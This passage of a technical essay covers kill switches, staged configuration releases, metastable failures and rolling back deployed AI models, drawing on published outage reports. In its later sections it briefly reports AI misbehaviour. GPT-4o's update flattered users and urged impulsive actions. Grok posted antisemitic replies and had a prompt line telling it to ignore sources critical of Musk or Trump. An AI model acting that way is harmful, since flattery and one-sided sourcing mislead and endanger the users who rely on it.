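The servers correctly skipped the "execute" rule, but later code tried to collect the rule's results, which did not exist. The resulting error made the server reject the entire request. This happened only on the older version of Cloudflare's proxy, and only for customers with a particular set of firewall rules, but those customers accounted for about 28% of the company's HTTP traffic.

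The outage lasted about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. The setting and its reversal each took about a minute to spread, so most of the outage fell between the automatic alerts at 08:50 and the reversal at 09:11. Login controls that kept staff from their tools added to the delay.

The bug had been in the code for many years. The kill switch had worked before, but only on other kinds of rules, so its earlier successes were poor evidence that it would work this time. CrowdStrike's wildcard rules had likewise worked for months without testing the missing 21st value. There was also no emergency. The testing tool did not affect customers' traffic, so engineers could have turned it off in stages with little downside.

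A change to an AI service's safety controls can cause similar damage. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter triggered faulty code. Customers saw more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers had restored the previous configuration and added capacity. Switching to an older Gemini model would not have helped, because all Gemini models depended on the same filter.

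### When the flag service fails

Some companies rent their feature-flag service from a supplier such as LaunchDarkly. According to LaunchDarkly, an Amazon Web Services outage on 20 October 2025 disrupted its service in two phases.

During the first phase, which lasted until 11:40 a.m. Pacific time, affected customers could not log in to LaunchDarkly's website or use its API to change flags. Most of their servers could still receive new settings, but the customers had no way to enter any, so they could not change the state of their kill switches.

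The second phase began at 11:48, when LaunchDarkly made a change to reduce the load on its website. The change sent flag traffic over an older route with empty caches. Customers' programs retried so often that they overwhelmed the delivery service, and about 99% of connections from customers' servers failed. LaunchDarkly could not add machines because Amazon was still having trouble supplying them, and delivery in the United States did not fully recover until just after midnight. LaunchDarkly is now moving the systems that coordinate its disaster recovery out of the Amazon region that failed.

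Losing contact with a flag service should do little immediate harm. According to a LaunchDarkly support page, a running program keeps the last values it received. A newly started program uses a default value written into its code until it can connect.

This did not protect FireHydrant, which sells incident management software. FireHydrant's *Service Status Update* (2025) reports that the company's cached flags expired at 19:08 UTC, 20 minutes after LaunchDarkly's change, and then defaulted to "false". For about 74 minutes, customers could not manually page a colleague through FireHydrant's website or Slack, so some engineers lost part of their recovery path during a widespread cloud outage. Automatic paging still worked, but one customer's single sign-on failed for 86 minutes.

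FireHydrant's engineers recovered by writing the correct flag values into the code and deploying it, although the outage had also made it harder to deploy fixes quickly. A company whose deployment system had failed completely could not have recovered this way.

### Staged release against instant release

The damage at Google and Cloudflare was widespread because the harmful settings reached every region or server within seconds. Releasing settings in stages, like software, would limit the damage, but it would also slow kill switches that are themselves settings, and one that takes an hour to arrive is of little use in an emergency.

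A simple model shows the conflict. Suppose that a setting spreads evenly across the machines over S minutes, and that monitoring stops a bad one after d minutes. The bad setting then reaches this share of the machines:

d / S, or all of them if d ≥ S

A kill switch released evenly over S minutes, like the change it must undo, takes an average of S/2 minutes to reach a server. Cloudflare's alerts came three minutes after the December change. If that change had been spread over an hour, it would have reached 3/60, or 5%, of the servers by then, but a kill switch released at the same speed would have taken an average of 30 minutes to reach each one. With a one-minute release, the average wait drops to 30 seconds, but a bad setting reaches every server before the alerts arrive. This model may overstate the benefit of staged release, because monitoring may take longer to detect a fault that affects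 only a few machines.

A slow process can also delay the repair after an instant change causes damage. On 14 July 2025, a configuration error at Cloudflare withdrew the internet routes to 1.1.1.1, its public DNS service, worldwide. Cloudflare (2025) reports that reverting the configuration restored traffic to about 77% of its normal level almost at once. But about 23% of the servers had automatically removed settings they needed, and the system for restoring those settings normally works through each location over several hours, for safety. Engineers tried the fix in test locations and then sped up the rollout, but it still took 34 minutes of the 62-minute outage.

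Azure Front Door is a Microsoft network that carries traffic for other companies' websites and applications. To reduce risk after two outages in October 2025, Microsoft slowed the release of customers' settings from 5–10 minutes to about 45 (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). These settings include firewall rules, so a customer under attack had to wait longer for a new rule to take effect everywhere. By March 2026, Microsoft had added protections on the servers and cut the time to about 20 minutes (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Azure Front Door*).

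After its own outages, Cloudflare decided that near-instant changes are useful but "rarely necessary". It built a system called Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and gives it the same staged release and automatic rollback as new software. Teams can use it for any configuration, including data files like the one that caused the November outage and control flags like the one involved in the December outage. Cloudflare says that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer go out instantly. The company does not say what the exceptions are, or whether a kill switch can take a faster route in an emergency.

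Some fast route seems necessary, but the rules for using it are hard to write. It would be unsafe to allow instant release whenever engineers turn something off, since Cloudflare's December outage began that way. Microsoft, by contrast, has blocked manual bypasses of its staged release. Its engineers used one on 9 October 2025 while cleaning up faulty data, and the data then crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. That cleanup could have waited for the normal process, but a fix in a real emergency might be needed sooner.

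Walcer and colleagues suggest matching the risk of a fix to the severity of the outage. They learned this partly from a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when a risky attempt to reduce the load made more systems fail. This rule would justify instant release for switching off a chatbot that was giving users dangerous advice, but not for Cloudflare's harmless testing tool.

### Keeping the last valid configuration

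When Cloudflare's servers receive a configuration they cannot use, they now also keep the last one that worked, where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, the software either lets traffic through with reduced functionality or blocks it, whichever is better for that product. Under this rule, Cloudflare's bot detection would have kept running on the previous file when it received the oversized one in November 2025. The rule alone would probably not have prevented the December outage, because the kill switch's setting was valid and the error came from code that ran afterwards.

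The stored configuration may also be bad. On 29 October 2025, a faulty configuration passed every health check in Azure Front Door's staged release because it crashed servers only later, when they cleaned up old data. By then, the release system had marked it as "last known good". Servers crashed around the world, and a further defect made them discard their local copies of customers' settings. They had to rebuild hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about 4.5 hours.

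Microsoft now makes servers finish processing a configuration before the release continues, and operators can return to any earlier known-good version. Each server also has a process called the Food Taster, which loads every new configuration first and handles no customer traffic. If it crashes, the processes serving customers never receive that configuration. In a January 2026 drill, engineers supplied a deliberately faulty configuration, and the system stopped the update within about five seconds without affecting customers.

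Like static stability, keeping the last valid setting can leave a dangerous model running, for example if the chatbot's gateway receives a damaged "off" message. Each gateway therefore needs to confirm to the flag service that it has applied the change, so that staff know which gateways to disconnect by other means.

### Remedies and the faults they cover

The remedies differ a good deal in which of the three outages they would have helped with. The table gives a rough judgement.

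| Remedy | Google, June 2025 | Cloudflare, December 2025 | LaunchDarkly, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the setting on each machine | No help, since the setting had to change | No help | Features keep working, but nobody can change them |
| Safe default values | A check that was off by default could have been enabled gradually | No help | FireHydrant's paging would have kept working |
| Second delivery channel | The button might have arrived sooner | No help, since delivery worked | Customers could have changed their flags |
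| Routine use of the switch | Might have exposed the slow rollout | Would have exposed the bug if tests included "execute" rules | Would have exposed bad defaults if tests cut off the flag service |

LaunchDarkly's *Choosing Fallback Values* advises that new or unproven features should default to off, while established features and those whose loss would do serious damage should default to on. Defaults need regular review because they can become stale, as LaunchDarkly's *Fallback Values* warns. A feature may be experimental when a developer writes "false" into the code and essential two years later. FireHydrant has begun giving all its production flags safe defaults.

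Neither default is safe for the chatbot in every case. If it is "off", a gateway that restarts while the flag service is down will take a healthy chatbot offline. If it is "on", a gateway that restarts during such an outage could turn a dangerous model back on after staff have switched it off. Storing the latest value on the gateway's disk solves both problems, since a restarted gateway can read it without the flag service. A new gateway has no stored value and still needs a default, which should probably be "off" for a model that can do serious harm.

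LaunchDarkly plans to let programs switch automatically from streaming, where the service sends changes over an open connection, to polling, where programs ask for changes at intervals. In the first phase of its outage, some streaming connections received no updates, but polling worked normally everywhere. Both channels deliver values from LaunchDarkly, so neither helps a customer who cannot enter a new value. That customer needs a separate way to set the most important switches, such as a file that an engineer can edit directly on each gateway.

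Meta's Defcon system turns off less important features when the company's services are overloaded (Meza, Gowda and colleagues, 2023). Each server keeps the state of its switches in memory, and changes reach servers in seconds. Changes take longer to reach phones, which download their regular configuration every six hours. A silent push notification takes about 30 minutes to reach all of them. In an emergency, staff can list the changed settings in a file that Meta's servers check whenever a phone sends a request, which gets the change to phones in a couple of minutes. Operators control Defcon with a command-line tool that Meta built to depend on as few other systems as possible. But the settings still travel through Meta's general configuration system, so a failure there could block the tool's commands.

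Meta tests Defcon's switches on small groups of users or servers, in some cases every week, and on all users every quarter. On 27 October 2022, demand for Facebook rose unexpectedly during the daily peak and nearly overloaded its servers. Operators averted an outage by turning off one group of features and, 40 minutes later, a second group. This is better evidence than a drill that the switches work, although the systems whose load they reduced were still working.

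The tests make the product worse for users. When Meza and colleagues tested the most severe level on a small sample of one product's users, time spent in the app fell by 11%. Users also sent in more problem reports during large tests. A company whose kill switch turns off the whole product would find it hard to justify a quarterly test on every user.

The chatbot company could instead switch off the model for 1% of users each month, occasionally with the flag service disconnected so that the switch relies on the file on the gateway. It should repeat the test whenever it adds a new kind of model or changes the gateway's code. These tests also ease the conflict between staged and instant release. Because the "off" setting has already been tried on a small group, staff can send it everywhere at once in an emergency with less risk of triggering code that has never run.

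## Recoveries that stall after the fault is removed

Users may still have no service after a rollback or kill switch has removed the faulty change from every machine. Google, OpenAI and Facebook all had to slow the return of machines or users after the outages described earlier, because a surge on restart could have overloaded their systems again. Sometimes an overload sustains itself after its cause is gone. In other cases, the faulty change converted or deleted something the old version needs, and reinstalling that version does not restore it.

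### Overloads that outlast their trigger

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term metastable failure for an overload that sustains itself after its trigger, such as a burst of users or a bad configuration, is gone. The overloaded system creates extra work for itself or does its normal work more slowly, so it stays overloaded. Its machines are busy but finish almost nothing useful. In an interview with Payette (2025), *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage*, co-author Aleksey Charapko compares such a system to a cereal box that a small jolt can knock over but that takes much more effort to set upright.

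Retries are the most common reason a recovery stalls after the fault is removed. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulates a server that can answer 10 requests per second and normally receives 9.5. A program that gets no answer within 9 seconds sends its request again, up to three times. The load rises to 20 requests per second for 200 seconds and then returns to 9.5, but the queue is still full 600 seconds later.

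A queue of 100 requests takes this server 100/10 = 10 seconds to work through, which is longer than the programs wait. By the time the server answers a request, the program has given up on it and sent another copy. The server therefore spends most of its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. If programs send each request *a* times on average, the server keeps up only while

9.5 × a < 10

so *a* must stay below about 1.05. Demand exceeds capacity as soon as programs retry more than one request in 19. If they send every request four times, demand is 38 per second.

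### Ending the overload

Load shedding means refusing some requests so the server can finish the others. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals to 8 per second after the surge, the simulated server recovered quickly. At that rate, the server can keep up even if programs retry a quarter of the requests once.

An engineer in a real outage would not know that 8 was low enough. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues prove in *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022) that a system always recovers if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible amplification. Here that is 10/4, or 2.5 requests per second, which would mean turning away about three-quarters of the users. If retries are unlimited, no load guarantees recovery. The real threshold is usually higher than the guaranteed one, and engineers tend to find it by trial and error while the service is down.

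Delays before retrying also help, if they are random and long enough. Suppose 100 requests fail at once. If all 100 programs retry 9 seconds later, they form another queue of 100 and the last ones time out again. If each program instead waits a random time of up to 400 seconds, the retries add an average of 0.25 requests per second, and total demand is 9.75 per second, just under capacity. If normal load is also cut to 8 per second, random delays of up to 100 seconds are enough, so users don't have to wait as long.

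Exponential backoff, which Google's Service Control lacked in June 2025, also makes each delay longer than the last. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model, in which growing delays eliminate the failure but make some users wait longer. The paper favors having the server answer original requests before retries, which also ends the failure in the model and avoids the extra delay. To do this, the server must be able to distinguish retries from original requests.

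A shorter queue can prevent the stall. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulate a server running at half its capacity of 10 requests per second, with clients that wait 5 seconds for a reply. After a ten-minute surge, the server stays stuck despite its spare capacity if its queue can hold 150 requests, which take 15 seconds to clear. It recovers if the queue can hold only 35, which take 3.5 seconds. Isaacs and colleagues say that control planes typically have this queue-and-server design, so the systems that carry out repairs are among those at risk.

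### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. About 45% of the triggers were hidden bugs or engineers' errors, such as faulty deployments. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers used load shedding in over 55% of them. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days.

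These counts show that undoing the trigger is often not enough to restore service. In April 2011, a network configuration change at AWS set off an outage of nearly 67 hours. Engineers rolled the change back, but they also had to shed load, add capacity and change how the system behaved. The counts do not measure how common metastable failures are among all outages, because companies mostly publish reports on severe incidents. Huang and colleagues also had to use their judgement where a report left out details.

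Losing a cache can cause overload, as retries can. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests per second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can accept 3,000 per second. If the cache is lost, all 3,000 go to the database, which times out, and the cache cannot refill because the database returns no answers. A rollback that restarts every cache server at once could cause this failure even if the old version works correctly.

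Huang and colleagues used internal data to study a metastable failure at Twitter, triggered by a load test on a busy day. Queued requests took up memory, the software spent more time clearing it, and the queue grew. Operators reduced the load to more than 20% below its level shortly before the peak, but the success rate kept falling. The service did not recover properly until they restarted it. Unlike load shedding, a restart discards the work already waiting.

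### Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025

Many of Amazon's other cloud services depend on DynamoDB, a database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program, the Planner, that regularly writes a DNS plan listing the load balancers that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently. Amazon gave the Enactor few dependencies so that it could help the system recover "in any scenario".

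Late on 19 October, one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan in Northern Virginia, another Enactor had applied a much newer one. The slow Enactor overwrote that newer plan. The other Enactor then ran its usual clean-up and deleted the old plan, which removed every address for DynamoDB in that region. With the active plan gone, none of the Enactors could apply a new one, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

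The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers had traced it to DNS by 12:38 a.m. Some of their internal tools were also broken, and they had to get those working with temporary fixes before they could continue. By 2:25 a.m., 157 minutes after the failure began, they had restored all the DNS records.

EC2, Amazon's service for renting machines, did not recover when DynamoDB did. Its management system holds a lease, or temporary claim, on each physical server and renews it by checking in every few minutes. These checks need DynamoDB, so the leases gradually ran out during the failure. Customers' running machines were unaffected, but EC2 could not start new machines on a server without a lease.

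At 2:25 a.m. the management system began trying to renew the leases on all these servers. There were so many that, as in the retry example, attempts timed out before the system could clear the queue, and it queued further attempts behind them. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

| Time on 20 October | Event | Time since DNS was restored |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restore DynamoDB's DNS records | 0 h 00 min |
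| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit new work and start restarting management machines | 1 h 49 min |
| 5:28 a.m. | All physical servers have leases again | 3 h 03 min |
| 6:21 a.m. | Network settings for new machines begin to arrive late | 3 h 56 min |
| 10:36 a.m. | Network settings arrive at normal speed | 8 h 11 min |
| 11:23 a.m. | Engineers begin lifting the limits on requests | 8 h 58 min |
| 1:50 p.m. | EC2 works normally | 11 h 25 min |

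According to AWS, there was "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation, so engineers proceeded cautiously and tried several other measures before restarting selected management machines. The restarts emptied the machines' queues, and limiting new work kept the queues from filling again. The leases were back 74 minutes after the restarts began. A rehearsed procedure might have saved much of the 109 minutes before the restarts, though engineers would still have needed time to recognise the problem.

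It would not have removed the next backlog. A new machine cannot communicate until another system sends out its network settings, and that system had hours of delayed changes to process, so EC2 was starting machines that could not yet reach anything. Amazon's load balancers, which divide traffic among machines, put some of these machines into service too early. The machines' health checks alternately failed and passed, so the load balancers kept removing working capacity and putting it back. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a metastable failure at a gaming company in which the number of active servers oscillated similarly, without the usual signs of overload.

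Three days after the outage, Charapko told Payette that he would "not be surprised" if it was partly a metastable failure. Amazon's later account supports him, at least for the leases. The trigger was gone by 2:25, but the system's own retries kept it overloaded until engineers intervened.

Amazon said it was building tests of the lease system's recovery and would limit incoming work to the systems that distribute network settings according to the length of their queue. The tests seem especially valuable because they cover the return to service as well as normal operation at full scale. Amazon also turned off the DNS automation worldwide until it had fixed the original defect.

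### Recovery plans that start with new machines

A common way to repair a cloud service is to replace a faulty machine with a new one. During the October outage, this made some services worse. Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. When credentials expired during the DynamoDB failure, Redshift tried to replace the machines, but the replacements could not start, and the affected groups of machines became unavailable to customers. AWS finished restoring them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after it had repaired DynamoDB's DNS.

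Lambda, which runs customers' programs on demand, lost machines when failed health checks triggered automatic terminations. It could not replace them, so engineers held back less urgent work until there was enough capacity again. LaunchDarkly, the feature-flag supplier, had the same difficulty that day.

Suppose the chatbot company rolls back by launching new servers with the old model and then shutting down the current ones. If launches fail, it cannot restore the old model, and if it shut down the current servers first, it loses the chatbot as well. It could keep the old model on the disks of its existing servers and load it there, or leave a few spare servers running. Spare servers are the only new capacity the company can count on in a cloud outage, when other customers are also trying to launch replacements.

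Automatic replacement should also stop if the replacements do not start, because an expired credential on a working machine may be much easier to fix than a missing machine. Redshift's engineers stopped its backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m., more than four hours after DynamoDB had recovered.

Adding capacity is a poor substitute for limiting retries, because the capacity can arrive late even when new machines launch successfully. In an experiment in *RetryGuard* (2025), programs using Amazon's default retry settings created a retry storm against DynamoDB. The database took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise and added more capacity than it needed, which raised its cost by about 20%.

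### Data and credentials that a rollback leaves changed

A rollback restores an old program, but the data it uses may have changed since it last ran. Suppose the chatbot company releases a new gateway on Monday that converts users' saved conversations to a new format. On Wednesday engineers discover a serious bug and reinstall the old gateway, which cannot read the converted conversations. They can restore Monday's backup and lose two days of messages, or write a program to convert everything back, though it cannot recover any information the first conversion discarded.

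The company can avoid this by splitting the change into several releases. It first releases a gateway that reads both formats but still writes the old one. Once that version has proved reliable, a later release starts writing the new format. Engineers can still roll back to the earlier version because it reads both. They delete the old copies only when they no longer expect to need them. This is slower and takes more storage, but it separates installing new software from making a change that nobody can undo.

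Clean-up jobs are particularly dangerous because they exist to delete old things. Amazon's Enactor deleted a DNS plan that was old but still in use. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in Cloudflare's February 2026 outage, a job meant to remove unused address blocks treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. Engineers reversed the change but still had to restore the missing configurations, and Cloudflare promised to redesign its rollback process.

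If a chatbot company stores only the last five versions of its model, and its engineers release five hurried fixes during an incident, the store will delete the last version that worked. It would be safer to keep the current known-good version, however many releases follow, until engineers have confirmed another.

An expired certificate can make an intact old version useless. A certificate identifies a program to other programs and is valid only until a set date. If engineers package a 90-day certificate with a version and restore that version 100 days later, the program will start, but other systems will reject its connections. Engineers can prevent this by storing certificates separately and renewing them regardless of which version is running. They should also test the known-good version regularly with current certificates and data, because its last run only showed that it worked under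 the conditions at that time.

### Minimum-version rules

Sometimes a security rule forbids the old version. Attackers who know of a hole in old software may try to reinstall it. Checking the software's digital signature does not stop them, because the developer really did make and sign that version. Some devices therefore store a minimum version number, *m*, and run version *v* only if

v ≥ m

Suppose version 7 of the chatbot's gateway lets attackers read other people's conversations. Version 8 fixes this and raises the minimum allowed version to 8. If version 8 is then found to corrupt users' messages, the gateway machines will reject version 7, even though it is still in the store and the deployment system works. Some devices keep the minimum in protected memory where it can only increase, so even the developer cannot lower it.

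An override would make the rollback possible, but an attacker could use it too. Waiting before raising the minimum allowed version is often a better compromise. The company could release version 8, watch it for two weeks and only then forbid version 7. During those two weeks, an attacker with enough access to install software could reinstall version 7 and bring back the security hole, so the delay makes less sense if attackers are already exploiting it.

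For an urgent security fix, the company can prepare another rollback version. Before raising the minimum version, its engineers patch only the security hole in version 7, number the result 9, and build and test it. Every gateway will accept version 9, which doesn't contain any other faults introduced in version 8. Without this preparation, the engineers would have to write a new release during an outage, and rolling back would depend on the build system, the tests and a colleague being available to approve it.

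## Rolling back a deployed AI model or feature

A deployed AI model's answers depend on the file that training produced and on several other parts. Engineers change these parts at different times, so they first have to work out which one to roll back. Restoring the file is usually slower than restoring ordinary software, because the file is huge and has to be loaded onto scarce, expensive chips.

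### The parts of a model release

| Part | What it does | How staff restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers from training, which turn a message into an answer | Load the stored file onto accelerators |
| Serving code | Runs the weights and returns the answers | Install an older package |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each conversation | Replace the text |
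| Safety filters | Check messages and answers for dangerous content | Restore an older filter or its settings |
| Routing rules | Choose the model and the machines for each request | Change the rules |
| Feature flags | Turn on extras such as memory or web search | Change the values |

Accelerators are the chips, such as GPUs, that do the model's calculations. The weights are the slowest part to restore because they can take up a thousand gigabytes, while a system prompt may be a page of text.

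A fault elsewhere in the system can look like a fault in the model. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 gave some less intelligent or malformed answers for more than two days. According to the company's notice, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), the cause was new serving software, which engineers rolled back.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes made in March and April 2026 to Claude Code, its programming assistant. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, then reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every turn instead, so Claude kept losing the reasoning behind its work, and engineers fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to the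 system prompt to keep answers short. This made Claude worse at programming, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. None of them altered the model's weights, so restoring an older model would not have fixed the problem.

### Choosing a version and finding its weights

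Staff should restore a combination of model, prompt and other parts that has worked before. Anthropic released a prompt instruction to keep answers short alongside a new model, Opus 4.7, but the instruction also harmed the older Opus 4.6. One later test showed a 3% drop for both models. Returning customers to Opus 4.6 without removing the instruction would not have fixed the problem. Staff therefore need a record of which versions ran together, stored where they can read it during an outage.

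A rollback also requires that the old weights still exist and that staff have permission to read them. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-factor login and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights. These make theft harder, but if a company guards its older models in the same way, a rollback depends on the service that holds the encryption keys, the login system and a second person who can approve the request.

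Storing an old model costs little compared with running it, so a company has little reason to delete the last known-good weights. It should store the matching serving code, prompt and filter settings with them. A model that still serves some customers is safer to roll back to than one in storage, because its parts evidently still work together. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI was still offering GPT-4.1 and o3 to programmers alongside its GPT-5 models. Once a company retires a model, a software update can stop it from loading, and nobody may notice.

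### Loading the old model

A rollback needs enough free accelerators of a suitable kind to run the old model. On 10 February 2026, one of the groups of machines that run GPT-5.2 for paying ChatGPT users was short of capacity for 105 minutes. OpenAI said the group had less spare capacity than expected because it had not fully recovered from an earlier reassignment of machines. Engineers refused some requests, turned off certain retries and brought in more machines, but some of the capacity they moved between subscription tiers was incompatible and caused further errors. A rollback that borrows machines from another model could have the same problem.

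Loading also takes time. Let M be the size of the weights, b the speed at which one group of accelerators can receive them, n the number of groups and B the total speed at which the version store can send. If all the groups load at once, this takes

t = M/b or nM/B, whichever is longer

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chatbot company's old model is 1,000 gigabytes and runs on 500 groups of accelerators. Each group can receive 12.5 gigabytes per second, so loading one copy takes 1,000/12.5 = 80 seconds. If the store can send only 250 gigabytes per second in total, sending all 500 copies takes 500 × 1,000/250 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

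The company can't take every group out of service at once without shutting down the chatbot. If it converts 50 groups at a time, each batch takes 200 seconds to load. If starting the serving code and checking some answers takes another 10 minutes per batch, the ten batches take about 2 hours and 13 minutes.

If the old model is already loaded on other machines, staff only have to redirect traffic, which might take a minute. A complete duplicate would need another 500 groups of accelerators. A cheaper compromise is to keep the old model on 50 extra groups, which could immediately serve a tenth of users. Their spare capacity would let engineers convert the other groups without turning anyone away. Storing the old weights on each machine's own disk also helps, because the machines then don't have to share the store's connection.

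These figures exclude problems with the deployment itself. On 14 January 2026, a deployment reduced capacity for two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5* (2026) shows that engineers had identified a problem within 11 minutes of the first public notice. The engineers needed about four hours to roll back the deployment and restore normal service.

The automation that assigns machines to models can also interfere with a rollback. On 4 March 2026, OpenAI had an outage of about half an hour after a protective mechanism paused some of this automation. Other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information, and when the pause ended, the system made all the changes at once. This took many model servers out of service, and engineers had to reassign machines by hand. Staff who pause automation during a rollback should therefore check the queued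 changes before restarting it.

### Moving users and checking the result

Once the old model is running, staff change the routing rules so that requests go to it. The systems that apply those rules must be working and have correct information about the machines. Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026) describes how mismatched settings across servers made the load balancers send too much traffic to some of them. Users had about two hours of errors across two incidents.

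Finishing a faulty deployment is sometimes quicker than rolling it back. On 12 February 2026, a routine deployment deleted a setting that ChatGPT's running servers needed to receive requests, and the share of successful requests fell by about 35%. The new servers had the correct setting, so service returned as the deployment finished. OpenAI reports full recovery within 20 minutes.

Rolling back a model while conversations are open creates extra work for the servers. As a model reads a conversation, it saves intermediate results in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each word it writes. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about his work keeping Anthropic's models running, Palcuie describes frequent incidents in which Claude's servers lose this cache and requests roughly double as errors appear. Rolling back would have a similar effect, because the older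 model can't use results cached from the newer weights. Engineers therefore need spare capacity or must move users gradually.

Logins can add to the surge. During an overload on 20 April 2026, OpenAI had to reduce the load on its login systems, and some ChatGPT users had to log in again. A rollback should keep users logged in if possible.

The conversations may also contain harmful answers. If the chatbot has recommended a dangerous dose to somebody, the restored model will read that answer as part of the conversation and may build on it. The company could start a new conversation for each affected user or attach a warning to the old one. It also has to decide whether software agents halfway through a task should finish, start again or stop.

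Staff then need to check that the fault is gone, but the tests that the bad version passed are a poor way to do this. Anthropic's tests and its staff's use of Claude Code did not at first reproduce the problems that users reported in March 2026. A useful check is one that the bad version fails and the restored version passes, so engineers may have to write a new test during the incident.

A rollback must also keep the bad version from coming back. On 25 July 2026, a faulty configuration broke a service that handles logins and other functions for ChatGPT. Engineers rolled it back in about 51 minutes, but a bug in the deployment system prevented the faulty configuration from being blocked. An automatic deployment applied it again, and a second outage began 94 minutes after the first had ended. OpenAI had to repeat the rollback and apply the block correctly.

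### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

The best-documented rollback to older model weights is OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced that the company had restored an earlier version because the new one was too flattering and agreeable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The company's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

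OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff monitored its use for two days, and by Sunday they were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm, though it gives no measurements. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours.

Neither account mentions an infrastructure failure, so this is a rough measure of how long a rollback takes when the infrastructure works. OpenAI took that long "to manage stability" and avoid causing new problems, which suggests that its engineers chose a cautious pace. They could perhaps have moved faster to fix a more dangerous fault, at a greater risk of an outage.

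The prompt change shows the value of first restoring or correcting the part that can be changed fastest. New instructions can steer a model's behaviour within minutes, but they leave its weights unchanged, and OpenAI evidently did not think the instructions were sufficient.

Users had the faulty model for four to five days, and the rollback took only one of them. OpenAI spent the rest noticing the problem and deciding what to do. Its automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. An automatic rollback would not have helped, because it reacts when a new version scores worse than the old one, and this version looked better on the measures OpenAI was using.

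OpenAI now treats such problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a release. It also promised to give more weight to the testers' impressions.

### Grok's old instructions

In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes in public replies on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update changed code that runs before the model and unexpectedly brought back old instructions on how to interpret users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X.

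xAI then removed the old instructions, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Its explanation concerns instructions and code, and it does not mention restoring older weights.

xAI turned off only Grok's public replies. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that users could still talk to Grok privately. This was reasonable if the faulty code served only the public account, as xAI's description suggests. Disabling the public replies stopped the harm where it was most visible, and staff could do this before they knew the cause. But 16 hours is a long time for a feature to misbehave in public, and as with GPT-4o, most of the delay came before anyone used the switch.

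A company can correct a prompt much faster when outsiders can read it. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's published prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's Igor Babuschkin told them the company had reverted the line "immediately" after they pointed it out. Publishing the prompt also lets outsiders check that the company has removed the line.

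### Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models three days after launching them, according to Stan (2026) in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The US government had ordered the company to deny foreign nationals access to both models, and Anthropic understood the order to be a response to a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to turn the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic disputed the danger because the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, previously known vulnerabilities.

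Anthropic's other models stayed available, so it could keep offering a service without loading an older one. Customers still had to switch models, and a program that requests Fable 5 by name fails until somebody changes the name or the program switches to another model automatically. A developer can prepare by telling customers in advance which model to use as a substitute and by having enough accelerators to serve them all.

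The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company under such an order may be unable to use some of the engineers who know the model best, for example to test a safer version. So its recovery plan should not depend on a few people who could all lose their access under the same order.

### Dependence on other companies

AI developers rent much of the infrastructure they need for a rollback. Between 19 and 23 July 2026, maintenance at infrastructure providers led to three outages at OpenAI, and the company's own rollback tools could not undo that maintenance.

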